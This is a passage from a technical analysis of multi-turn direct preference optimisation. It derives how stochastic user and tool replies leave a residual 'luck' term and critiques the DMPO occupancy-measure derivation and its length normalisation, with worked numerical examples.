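$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The right-hand side is an instance of potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) analysed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* as a way to guide a learning agent with extra rewards. Carelessly chosen extra rewards can change which behaviour is best. For instance, an agent that gets a bonus for each step towards a goal may walk in circles to collect it repeatedly. Ng and colleagues proved that the optimal policy stays the same if the bonus is the potential of the next state minus that of the current one, where the potential is some function $\Phi$ of the state. The agent then loses whatever it gained by moving to a state of higher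 potential when it goes back. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) summarises the other half of their result, that no other additive change is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy under arbitrary transition dynamics.

In DPO the potential is the soft value function. With the shaped reward, the partition function equals 1 at every state, because it is the sum of the optimal policy's probabilities. Single-turn DPO has this property at the prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues extend it, along with the family of equivalent rewards, to every state along the trajectory. They prove that the shaped reward yields the same optimal policy and the same preferences as the original. The result for preferences also requires that the compared trajectories share a start state and end in a terminal state of zero value, since otherwise the potentials at the ends would change the comparison.

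Comparisons of complete trajectories therefore can't show at which turn a reward arrived. In the two-branch example, if choosing A earns $\ln 2$ immediately and the rewards for the good and bad actions after it are each lower by $\ln 2$, every return stays the same, and so do the preferences, the optimal policy and the log-ratios. A log-ratio measures the turn's advantage, which is its own reward plus the change it causes in expected future reward, net of penalties.

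Rafailov and colleagues looked for such advantages in a 2.8-billion-parameter model they had trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant receives an offer of 38,000 dollars for an entry-level position. The researchers changed a correct summary to mention 250,000 dollars and a management position, and the log-ratios were low at the altered words and roughly unchanged elsewhere. The preference labels had applied only to whole summaries, so the model had learned to locate the errors by itself. But this result is qualitative and comes from a few hand-edited single responses.

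Another experiment tested a prediction about search. The telescoping identity implies that searching for the continuation with the most reward and the best final value is the same as searching for the most probable continuation under the optimal policy. On 256 test prompts, with GPT-4 as judge, keeping five candidate continuations at each step raised the win rate by 10–15% over ordinary decoding. Keeping more made the summaries far longer and lowered the win rate. The gain is consistent with the theory, though searching for more probable text might also help for other reasons.

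### How later work has used the result

Several later papers build on the derivation. *MuSC* (2025) repeats it step by step to obtain a token-level loss for following complex instructions, and *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that a DPO-trained policy is soft-optimal. Both apply the derivation to tokens, where transitions are deterministic because each token is appended to the existing text. Their agreement supports the algebra but provides little evidence about agents that talk to users.

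*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) has a similar result for language agents, but with ordinary expected returns instead of soft values. Adding up the advantages of the tokens in a turn cancels the values at every point inside the turn and leaves the advantage of the whole turn. The same reasoning applies to soft values, so the DPO loss is the same whether we treat tokens or turns as actions. Terms can fail to cancel only at the steps where outside text arrives.

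*TGDPO* (2025) derives a token-level method differently. It bounds the objective for a whole response from above by a series of separate problems, one for each token. Since a bound is not an equality, the telescoping argument doesn't automatically apply to them.

A more practical doubt is how well log-ratios work as rewards on unfamiliar text. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared them with conventional reward models trained from the same six language models on the same preference data. The log-ratios were less accurate when responses were paraphrased or translated, because they depended more on the exact wording. On mathematics and code, which neither kind of model had seen in training, the log-ratios did about as well or better.

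In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Its log-ratios ranked correct routes above incorrect ones in 99.3% of test pairs, but the model couldn't generate a single correct route. A policy can therefore rank nearly all the pairs in a dataset correctly and still be unable to generate a correct response.

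## What is left over when users or tools reply unpredictably?

When replies can vary, the values of the intermediate states no longer cancel exactly, because each turn's identity contains the average value of the possible next states.

### Repeating the sum with random replies

With random replies, the score of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state, $r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a]$. The single-turn solution applies with this score, and solving it for the reward gives

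$$r(s_t,a_t) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} + V(s_t) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big].$$

When one adds up the turns, $V(s_1)$ from the second turn no longer meets an identical term from the first. It meets the expectation of $V(s_1)$ before the reply arrived. Pairing the terms in this way gives

$$R(\tau) = \beta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} + V(s_0) + \underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{T-2}\Big(V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big)}_{L(\tau)}.$$

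The last turn adds nothing to $L$ because the episode ends there. Subtracting two trajectories that start from the same state cancels $V(s_0)$ and leaves $L(\tau^w) - L(\tau^l)$.

Each term of $L$ is positive if the reply was better for the model than average and negative if it was worse, and it averages to zero over the replies that could have followed the turn. But each trajectory in a preference pair contains only one sampled reply per turn, so $L$ need not be equal for the two trajectories.

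$L$ vanishes when transitions are deterministic, but it can also vanish when they are not. If a user might write "seven" or "7 pm" and the booking is equally easy either way, the two resulting states have the same value and $L$ is zero. $L$ depends on how much the reply changes this value, however much the wording varies.

*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) derives the same term for ordinary expected returns. In its example, two people pick lottery numbers and one of them wins. Both choices had the same expected reward, so the difference in their winnings is luck. The paper treats the environment's randomness as the moves of a second agent, nature, and splits the return into the average return from the start, the advantages of the agent's actions (skill) and the advantages of nature's moves (luck). In DPO, the scaled log-ratios are the skill part, so their sum plus $V(s_0)$ is the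 return without the luck.

*Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the decomposition to agents that see only a history of observations, as a model does in a dialogue. A user may have wanted a table at seven all along, but if nothing in the history reveals it, the user's answer is random given that history. In this version, luck also includes any randomness in the reward itself, such as a noisy rating.

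### Terms (A), (B) and (C)

Xiong and colleagues derive this equation for tasks where only the outcome is scored, and label its three parts. Term (A) is the sum of scaled log-ratios, term (B) is the value of the prompt, and term (C) is the luck. Term (C) is usually infeasible to compute directly because it requires soft values and an average over unobserved replies.

They do give a bound on its size. With a probability of at least 0.9,

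$$|C| \le 4\Big(\sum_t \sigma_t^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the next state's value, given the history and the model's turn. The square root appears because good and bad luck partly offset each other over an episode. If ten replies each move the value with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of their sum is about 0.32, and it takes forty such replies to double it. The bound for ten replies is 1.26. That is more than the largest possible difference in return when success earns 1 and failure 0, so the bound alone can't show that the residual is harmless.

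Setting term (C) to zero gives what Xiong and colleagues call the multi-turn DPO (M-DPO) loss, which is the same as the ETO loss. They state that it is valid only with deterministic transitions. If a person or another language model writes the replies, they say, the loss is biased and cannot lead to the optimal policy. They suggest estimating term (C) with a learned value network then, but leave this to future work. They also prove a guarantee for random, unknown transitions. However, the algorithm in the proof estimates the transition probabilities, and the practical version replaces that step with a loss such as M-DPO.

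Xiong and colleagues, like Song and colleagues, mask the tool's tokens, and *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) excludes all text generated by the environment from its loss. Masking does not affect term (C), because that term comes from how a reply changes the reward the model can still earn, not from the reply's probability.

Other derivations have the same restriction. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, start from the premise that DPO's formula for the optimal policy suits only one-step problems and deterministic transitions. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) builds a multi-step DPO loss from the distributions of states and actions that policies visit, and also uses deterministic transitions to simplify the terms that would otherwise remain.

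### The two-branch example with a random reply

Suppose that A now leads, with probability 1/2, to the state where the good action earns $\ln 3$, and otherwise to a state where both actions earn 0. Everything else is as before, so $\beta = 1$, the reference policy gives each action a probability of 1/2, and B leads to no reward.

The lucky state has a value of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ and the unlucky one a value of 0, so before the reply the expected value after A is 0.347. The value at the start is

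$$V(s_0) = \ln\left(\tfrac12 e^{0.347} + \tfrac12\right) \approx 0.188,$$

and the optimal policy picks A with a probability of about 0.586. In the lucky state it takes the good action with probability 3/4, as before.

| Trajectory | Return | Sum of log-ratios | Sum plus V(start) | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, lucky state, good | 1.099 | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.347 |
| A, lucky state, bad | 0 | −0.535 | −0.347 | 0.347 |
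| A, unlucky state, either | 0 | 0.158 | 0.347 | −0.347 |
| B, either | 0 | −0.188 | 0 | 0 |

For the first trajectory, the log-ratios and $V(s_0)$ account for 0.752 of the return of 1.099, and the remaining 0.347 is luck. Raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model prefer this trajectory to one through B 75% of the time, but the log-ratios imply 68%. The same raters are indifferent between an unlucky trajectory through A and one through B, since both return 0, but the log-ratios imply a 59% preference for A because the policy favours A as the better choice regardless of the outcome.

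No other policy satisfies the identity on every trajectory either, whatever constant replaces $V(s_0)$. In the unlucky state both actions have a return of 0, so the policy must give each a probability of 1/2, and their log-ratios are 0. The first turn's log-ratio plus the constant must therefore also be 0. The first turn is the same in the lucky state, so the second turn's log-ratio there must equal the whole return, which is $\ln 3$ for the good action and 0 for the bad one. This requires probabilities of 3/2 and 1/2, which add up to 2 instead of 1. In general, if the reference policy gives every action a positive probability, a policy can satisfy the identity everywhere only if all the replies that can follow a turn lead to states of equal soft value.

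More data doesn't solve this. If we draw unlimited independent pairs from the reference policy and label them exactly by the Bradley-Terry model, the policy that minimises the loss picks A about 57% of the time and the good action in the lucky state about 69% of the time. The optimal policy picks them 59% and 75% of the time. With deterministic transitions, the same procedure would recover the optimal policy exactly. Here, no policy can reproduce all the comparisons at once, so the one that minimises the loss is a compromise between them. The error is modest in this example and depends on which pairs the dataset contains.

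Luck averages out if one estimates returns before averaging. Zhang and Ying compare trajectories from a policy with trajectories from a slightly altered copy, and ask several raters about each pair to estimate the difference in return. Averaging these estimates gives the difference in value between the two policies. This takes many trajectories. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) tested a related method on a five-by-five grid with random movement and ten-step episodes, and had every algorithm collect 1,000 trajectories between policy updates because the signal was so noisy.

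### When the outcome decides the winner

Luck averages to zero over all trajectories, but not over the winning ones. In the example, suppose we always label the trajectory with the higher return as the winner and discard ties, as Song and colleagues do. Then every winner is (A, lucky state, good), which has a luck of 0.347. If the losers come from the reference policy, their average luck is about −0.05.

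If both trajectories begin with A, the first turn's log-ratios are identical and cancel. When a lucky success is preferred to an unlucky failure, training can then widen the margin only by changing the second-turn probabilities, for example by making the good action more probable than 3/4. The loss therefore treats a difference caused by the reply as if the later choice had caused it.

The labelling rule can also reverse which first action looks better. Suppose the assistant from the restaurant dialogue can either ask for a time or guess one. Asking always returns 0.8, because the question uses up some of the user's patience. A guess is right 60% of the time and returns 1; otherwise it returns 0. Let $\beta = 0.1$, let the reference policy guess half the time, and suppose the assistant makes no further choices. The expected return of guessing is 0.6, lower than the 0.8 from asking, and the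 optimal policy guesses about 12% of the time.

If the label always favours the higher return, guessing beats asking in 60% of comparisons. Minimising the loss matches that frequency by setting the gap between the scaled log-ratios to $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.405$, which yields a policy that guesses 98% of the time. The labels don't reflect that guessing wins by only 0.2 but loses by 0.8. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model instead, larger gaps in return produce more lopsided preferences. Guessing then wins about 45% of comparisons, and the fitted policy guesses 14% of the time, close to the optimum.

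Deterministic preference labels violate the Bradley-Terry model even in a deterministic environment, where training on them keeps widening the margin. In that environment they still favour the action that leads to the higher return, but when replies are random they favour the action that wins more often, which may have the lower expected return.

Raters who follow the regret model of preferences would avoid the problem, because they judge the decisions and disregard luck. Rafailov and colleagues note that Contrastive Preference Learning, which assumes this model, works for general decision processes. A human reading a dialogue might well forgive an assistant whose sensible question got an unhelpful answer, but an automatic check of the final result measures only the outcome.

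Reinforcement learning that gives a whole trajectory a single score has a related difficulty. *RTPO* (2026) analyses methods that sample several trajectories from one query and subtract the group's average return from each trajectory's return. By a given turn, the trajectories may have reached very different states. The differences in value between these states can match or exceed the advantage of the turn being assessed, and later randomness adds more noise. DPO's telescoping sum accounts for the differences caused by the model's own earlier turns, so only those caused by the replies remain.

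### Why reweighting whole trajectories assumes control over the replies

Song and colleagues and Truong and colleagues both base their derivations on reweighting whole trajectories by reward. This favours trajectories with lucky replies from users or tools, as well as those with good turns by the model.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains why. The framework gives each step a yes-or-no variable for whether it was optimal, and the probability of a yes grows exponentially with the step's reward. Conditioning on every step being optimal makes each trajectory's probability proportional to its original probability times the exponential of its return. A trajectory-level partition function normalises this same reweighting.

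Reweighting trajectories changes only the actions in a deterministic environment, but in a stochastic one it also makes favourable replies more probable, because a good outcome is evidence of favourable replies as well as good actions. Levine describes this as an agent that controls both its actions and the environment's dynamics, and is penalised for moving the dynamics away from the true ones.

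With a reference policy and $\beta$ included, the score of an action becomes

$$r(s,a) + \beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{V(s')/\beta}\mid s,a\big] \quad\text{instead of}\quad r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,a\big].$$

The first expression is always at least as large as the second, and one very good outcome can dominate the first even if bad outcomes are likely. Levine calls the resulting values optimistic and the behaviour risk-seeking.

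In the two-branch example, reweighting whole trajectories gives A a probability of 0.6 and, after A, gives the lucky reply a probability of 2/3. The trajectory (A, lucky state, good) then has a probability of $0.6 \times 2/3 \times 3/4 = 0.3$. Its reference probability is 1/8, so the probability ratio is 2.4. The partition function is 1.25, and $\ln 2.4 + \ln 1.25 = \ln 3$, which is the return. The identity holds on every trajectory of this distribution, but only because the reweighting makes the lucky reply more likely than it really is. A model can produce the 0.6 and the 3/4 by changing its own choices, but it can't produce the 2/3 because it doesn't control the reply.

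The distortion grows as $\beta$ shrinks. For the assistant that can guess a time, with $\beta = 0.1$, guesses under the reweighted distribution are correct more than 99.9% of the time, and the assistant guesses in 82% of dialogues, compared with 12% under the optimal policy. The single-partition-function derivation therefore gives the wrong policy. Training with the ETO loss need not produce the 82% figure, because the loss contains only the model's own log-ratios and its result depends on the pairs and labels.

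Levine corrects this by holding the dynamics fixed and letting only the policy change. The expected value of the next state then replaces the optimistic term, which gives the soft Bellman equation used at the start of this section. Each state again has its own partition function, and no single one covers the whole trajectory.

Treating a trajectory as one response also obscures the model's ability to react to what it reads. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) proves that in some stochastic problems, any policy that fixes its whole output in advance has a value at least 0.5 lower than the best step-by-step policy, which achieves a value of 1 in the proof's example. With deterministic transitions, the two kinds of policy are equally good because the model can foresee every reply.

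### Which environments are close to deterministic

Code interpreters, such as the one in Xiong and colleagues' mathematics tasks, are the clearest case of deterministic replies. Exceptions include programs that draw random numbers, read the clock or run close to a time limit. Scripted feedback is also deterministic. *DRIFT* (2026) trains models to correct their answers over several turns, with a checker that responds to each wrong answer with a fixed message such as "Incorrect, please try again". The paper assumes that transitions are deterministic and leaves out the noise that a real user would add.

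People are not deterministic in this sense, and neither are language models that simulate users when sampled at a non-zero temperature. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At temperature zero, a simulated user always picks the most probable token, so the same history should give the same reply. Live websites change their stock, prices and layout between visits. *DPO Meets PPO* gives an external search engine as an example of a tool that makes transitions stochastic, since the text it returns becomes part of the next state.

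Recording the random numbers behind a simulated user's replies does not remove the luck term. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a device of this kind in its analysis of multi-turn training. It writes each random tool response as a fixed function of some noise, so the whole episode is predictable once the noise is known. But the model still has to choose its turn before the noise takes effect, so its log-ratio can reflect only the average over replies. Using the same random numbers in every episode of a task would make transitions deterministic, but the model would then learn to deal with one particular run of the simulated user.

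Whether a step counts as random also depends on which components one trains. Rafailov and colleagues describe a system in which a language model rewrites a user's request and an image generator draws the result. In their example, the user asks for a Minotaur in New York. One rewritten prompt correctly specifies a man's body with a bull's head, but the generator draws a bull and the user rejects the image. Rafailov and colleagues propose training both models together, which makes each step of the image generation an action of the policy and leaves the transitions deterministic. If one trained only the language model, the generator's output would be an outside reply, and a valid prompt would be partly blamed for the bull. The rejection would be only partly bad luck, though, because the accepted image came from a more descriptive prompt that was easier for the generator to follow.

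## Does an occupancy-measure constraint remove the dependence on state?

When replies are random, the terms that fail to cancel all depend on the states a trajectory passes through. In Direct Multi-turn Preference Optimization (DMPO), Shi and colleagues try to remove this dependence by changing the penalty in the objective so that one partition function serves every state. They obtain a constant partition function, but their formula leaves out a restriction on which states a policy can visit, and adding it brings back state-dependent terms.

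### A penalty on visits instead of choices

The KL penalty used so far compares the choices that two policies make in a given state. DMPO compares how often they visit each pair of state and action. The discounted occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ is

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} w_t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a\mid\pi), \qquad w_t = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^t}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

To draw a sample from this distribution, one runs the policy for an episode of $T$ turns, picks turn $t$ with probability $w_t$, and records that turn's state and action. Later turns have smaller weights when the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, every weight approaches $1/T$.

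The DMPO objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}}\big[r(s,a)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(d^{\pi}\,\|\,d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big).$$

The first term is the expected discounted return, multiplied by a constant. The second penalises the policy for visiting different state-action pairs from the reference policy. If each pair is treated as a single option, the algebra from single-turn DPO gives

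$$d^{*}(s,a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}.$$

This sum covers all states as well as all actions, so $Z$ is a single number. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{d^{*}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)} + \beta\log Z,$$

with the same log-partition term at every turn of every trajectory.

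### Why the transition probabilities drop out

An occupancy measure depends on how users and tools reply, and nobody knows those probabilities. But a state in a language task contains the whole history, so there is only one way to reach it, and its occupancy is a single product:

$$d^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) = w_t\,P(s_0)\,\prod_{k=0}^{t}\pi(a_k\mid s_k)\,\prod_{k=0}^{t-1}P(s_{k+1}\mid s_k,a_k).$$

As in the ETO loss, the transition probabilities are the same for both policies and cancel in the ratio. So do the weight and the probability of the prompt, which leaves

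$$\log\frac{d^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)}{d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s_t,a_t)} = \sum_{k=0}^{t}\log\frac{\pi(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k\mid s_k)}.$$

The occupancy ratio at a turn includes the model's choices at all earlier turns, so an early log-ratio enters the loss more often than a late one.

Shi and colleagues print a formula in which the product of action probabilities stops at $t-1$ and omits the current action. This must be a slip, because the last action of each trajectory would then have no effect on the loss, and a one-turn loss would contain no trainable term. Their final loss does include the last action, and they prove that it becomes single-turn DPO as $\gamma$ approaches zero. Both require the product to run to $t$.

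Kong and colleagues reuse the derivation for their own method, SDPO, and repeat the shortened product. They then sum the rewards over segments of equal length and get a loss in which each turn's log-ratio appears once. Those equal weights do not follow from the occupancy measure, because in a three-turn segment the full product would count the first log-ratio three times, the second twice and the last once. The soft-value derivation does give equal weights, for a penalty on the policy.

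Kong and colleagues also object that DMPO applies the discount twice, once in the occupancy measure and once in the preference model. But the discount in the occupancy measure cancels in the ratio, so only the one in the preference model appears in the loss.

### Does the motive from imitation learning carry over?

Shi and colleagues take the occupancy penalty from imitation learning, in which a model learns from an expert's recorded behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy the expert's actions in the states the expert visited. After one mistake, the model may reach a state that no expert trajectory contains, where it is more likely to make another, and these compounding errors take it further from the expert's path. Methods that match the expert's occupancy measure also encourage the model to return to states the expert visits. In the paper's illustration, a model under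 a policy constraint chooses uniformly among its actions in an unfamiliar state, while a model under an occupancy constraint chooses the action that leads back to the expert's path.

*Dual RL* (Sikchi, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) derives imitation learning from the same kind of objective by setting the reward to zero and using the expert's occupancy measure as the reference. DMPO's reference is instead a model fine-tuned on expert trajectories, so its occupancy measure includes the states the model reaches through its own mistakes.

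The training data also differ. Nachum and Dai (2020) point out in *Reinforcement Learning via Fenchel-Rockafellar Duality* that occupancy-matching methods typically interact with the environment during training, so the learner finds out where its mistakes lead. The DMPO loss contains only the states in a fixed set of preference pairs. The rejected trajectories do include some states that follow a mistake, but the ETO loss of Song and colleagues can use the same trajectories.

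A more basic obstacle is that the state contains the whole history. A car that drifts out of its lane can steer back to a position the expert also passed through. An assistant that books a table for the wrong time can apologise and rebook, but the mistake stays in the transcript, so the new state is not on the expert's path. One could define the state more loosely, for instance as the open web page, and the agent could then return to a state the expert visited. But several histories would lead to that state, and its occupancy would be a sum over them, so the transition probabilities would generally no longer cancel. The cancellation therefore relies on the state containing the whole history, which also prevents a literal return to the expert's path.

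With full histories as states, the occupancy penalty is in fact a weighted sum of ordinary policy penalties. Putting the cumulative log-ratio into the definition of the KL divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(d^{\pi}\,\|\,d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big) = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\Big(\sum_{t=k}^{T-1}w_t\Big)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k\mid s_k)}\right].$$

The coefficient falls from turn to turn, so in a ten-turn task with $\gamma$ close to 1, the penalty for departing from the reference policy is about ten times as large at the first turn as at the last. This may prevent some early mistakes if the reference policy is good, but it adds no separate incentive to recover from them. Shi and colleagues take DMPO's gains over supervised fine-tuning as a sign that errors compound less, but the ETO loss, which has no occupancy penalty, also beats supervised fine-tuning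 in their tests.

### Flow constraints

The closed form with a constant $Z$ is the best distribution over state-action pairs if one may choose any distribution at all. But a policy chooses only actions, and the actions and the environment together determine how often each state occurs. An occupancy measure must therefore satisfy a flow constraint at every state $s'$ after the first:

$$\sum_{a}d(s',a) = \gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,d(s,a).$$

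The left side is the total mass at $s'$, and the right side is the mass that earlier choices send there, discounted by one turn. At the first turn, each prompt's mass must equal $w_0$ times that prompt's frequency. Nachum and Dai describe such constraints as conservation of flow.

Leaving them out causes an error even in single-turn DPO. Suppose users send the two prompts from the start of this reference, whose partition functions were 2.793 and 4.710, equally often. The closed form replaces both partition functions with their average, 3.752, but it assigns 37% of the mass to the first prompt and 63% to the second, because higher rewards are easier to obtain for the second. The split should stay equal, since training a model doesn't change which prompts users send. If the constant were valid, responses to different prompts could be compared without a correction, and the earlier example showed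 that they can't.

Now take the deterministic two-branch example and let $\gamma$ approach 1, so that each of the two turns has a weight of 1/2. Under the reference policy, A and B have a mass of 1/4 each at the first turn, and the four actions at the second turn have 1/8 each. With $\beta = 1$, the reward of $\ln 3$ for the good action after A multiplies its mass by 3 and leaves the others unchanged, so

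$$Z = \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac38 + \tfrac18 + \tfrac18 + \tfrac18 = 1.25.$$

After dividing by 1.25, choosing A has a mass of 0.2, but the two actions in the state after A have masses of 0.3 and 0.1, for a total of 0.4. Only A leads to that state, so the total there can be at most 0.2. The first turn also has a mass of 0.4 and the second 0.6, although every policy spends exactly half its turns on each, so no policy can produce this distribution.

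One can still extract a policy by dividing each entry by the total for its state. This gives A and B a probability of 1/2 each, and the good action after A a probability of 3/4. It is the same short-sighted policy that resulted from applying the single-turn formula to immediate rewards. The match is exact in general, because

$$\frac{d^{*}(s,a)}{\sum_b d^{*}(s,b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)}, \qquad \sum_b d^{*}(s,b) = \frac{Z(s)}{Z}\sum_b d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,b),$$

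where $Z(s)$ is the partition function computed from the immediate reward at $s$. The state-dependent partition function has moved into the mass of each state, where it makes rewarding states more common than the policy's choices would.

### State values return with the constraints

To find the best distribution that a policy can actually produce, one adds the flow constraints to the objective with Lagrange multipliers. There is one multiplier $V(s)$ for each state, and it measures how much the objective would improve if a little more mass arrived at $s$. Setting the derivative with respect to each $d(s,a)$ to zero gives

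$$d^{*}(s,a) = \frac{1}{\tilde Z}\,d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a]-V(s)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $V = 0$ after the last turn and $\tilde Z$ is again a constant. The exponent now contains the value of the current state and the expected value of the next one, as the identity for the policy penalty did.

This result is much older than DMPO. Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, maximised the expected reward while limiting the KL divergence between a new policy's state-action distribution and that of the observed data. They imposed flow constraints for a process that runs indefinitely, and the multipliers on those constraints are a value function. Without the KL limit, the same Lagrangian gives the classical Bellman equation. Nachum and Dai derive the discounted version, with a penalty instead of a limit. Sikchi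 and colleagues group relative entropy policy search with AlgaeDICE and OptiDICE, which also optimise a regularised return over distributions that satisfy the constraints.

Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017) compare the two kinds of penalty in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*. A KL penalty on the joint distribution of states and actions gives a solution with one normalising constant, while a penalty on the choice of action gives one normaliser per state and a soft Bellman equation. In both solutions, the exponent contains the advantage, which includes the values of the current and next states. Shi and colleagues are therefore right that an occupancy penalty allows a single normaliser, but they put the reward in the exponent where the advantage should be.

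In the two-branch example, the constraints change the solution as follows.

| State and action | Reference mass | Closed form with constant Z | Best attainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, A | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.293 |
| Start, B | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.207 |
| After A, good | 0.125 | 0.300 | 0.220 |
| After A, bad | 0.125 | 0.100 | 0.073 |
| After B, each action | 0.125 | 0.100 | 0.104 |

In the last column, the mass after A matches the mass of choosing A. The policy picks A with probability about 0.586, compared with 2/3 under the ordinary policy penalty, because the occupancy penalty weights a departure at the first turn twice as heavily as one at the second. The objective reaches 0.188, whereas the closed form implies a maximum of $\ln 1.25 \approx 0.223$, which no policy can reach.

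### The loss can still have the right target

The returning values need not spoil the comparison of trajectories. Suppose that transitions are deterministic, every trajectory has the same number of turns, and preferences follow the discounted return. The constant $\tilde Z$ can then be absorbed into the multipliers, by raising each of them according to the number of turns remaining. Solving the corrected formula for the reward, multiplying by $\gamma^t$ and adding up the turns gives

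$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) = \beta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\log\frac{d^{*}(s_t,a_t)}{d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s_t,a_t)} + V(s_0).$$

The intermediate values telescope as before, and $V(s_0)$ cancels between two trajectories with the same start. In the example, the occupancy log-ratios add up to twice the first turn's log-ratio plus the second turn's. The sum is 0.722 for (A, good) and −0.376 for a trajectory through B. The difference is $\ln 3$, which equals the difference in return.

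The sum of occupancy log-ratios is therefore correct, although the argument for it is wrong. The constant $Z$ plays no part in removing the state-dependent terms, and the same cancellation occurs in the ETO loss for the ordinary policy penalty. The two losses correspond to different penalties.

When replies are random, the luck term from the previous section remains, now discounted and computed from the new multipliers. Cancelling the transition probabilities from the occupancy ratio does not remove it. An occupancy penalty therefore does not solve the remaining problem of unpredictable users and tools.

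### What Shi and colleagues concede

Shi and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. After the derivation, they write that the optimum may be unattainable for an arbitrary reward, because each new state consists of the old state, the action and the reply. They conclude that no loss can rigorously optimise the objective in general multi-turn environments, but call DMPO a good approximation that is exact "in many cases".

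The first part of the concession is correct, although the difficulty is not special to language agents. Flow constraints apply to every Markov decision process. How often the closed form is exact can also be worked out. With deterministic transitions, the mass it assigns to a state equals the mass sent there only if

$$r(s_t,a_t) = \beta\log Z(s_{t+1})$$

at every turn before the last, where $Z(s_{t+1})$ again comes from immediate reward. In the example, choosing A would have to earn $\ln 2$, but it earns nothing.

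Tasks that reward only the outcome almost never meet this condition. All rewards before the last turn are zero, so $Z$ at the last state would have to equal 1. But $Z$ there is greater than 1 if success earns a positive reward, failure earns zero and the reference policy has any chance of success from that state. Shi and colleagues tested DMPO on WebShop, ScienceWorld and ALFWorld, all of which they describe as giving a final reward between 0 and 1. With rewards defined this way, the closed form is unattainable in all three.

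Potential-based shaping offers a better defence, because it can move reward between turns without changing preferences between complete trajectories. With the right potential, the closed form is attainable for the shaped reward. When transitions are deterministic and the two trajectories have the same start and length, "exact in many cases" is a fair description of the loss, but not of the formula from which Shi and colleagues derive it.

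Shi and colleagues' claim that no loss can do better in general is too strong, since the learned value network that Xiong and colleagues suggest could in principle supply the missing term. Shi and colleagues also do not bound the error of their approximation. Peters and colleagues also approximate, requiring mass to balance only on average over chosen features of the states. However, their method still keeps a value function to enforce that weaker condition, while the DMPO derivation has nothing that enforces balance.

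### The term that depends on length

Even if one accepts the constant $Z$, it does not cancel when the two trajectories have different numbers of turns. Each turn contributes one copy of $\beta\log Z$, so the undiscounted comparison leaves

$$\beta\log Z\,(T_w - T_l).$$

With discounting, the number of turns $T$ becomes $(1-\gamma^{T})/(1-\gamma)$.

This remainder can be large. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, one in ten turns under the reference policy is final, and half of the final turns earn a reward of 1 while all other turns earn 0. Then $Z = 0.95 + 0.05\,e^{10} \approx 1{,}102$, and $\beta\log Z \approx 0.70$. A two-turn difference in length leaves a remainder of 1.4, which is more than the difference of 1 in return between success and failure. To remove it, Shi and colleagues divide each trajectory's summed reward by its discounted number of turns.

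## What does length normalisation cancel, and what does it change?

For a preferred trajectory of seven turns and a rejected one of four, DMPO's constant partition function leaves $3\beta\log Z$ in the difference between the returns. This is 2.1 if $\beta\log Z$ is 0.70, as in the earlier example. Shi and colleagues remove the term by comparing average reward per turn instead of total reward. This completes the derivation of the DMPO loss, but it changes which trajectory the preference model predicts raters will choose.

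### Dividing by the discounted length

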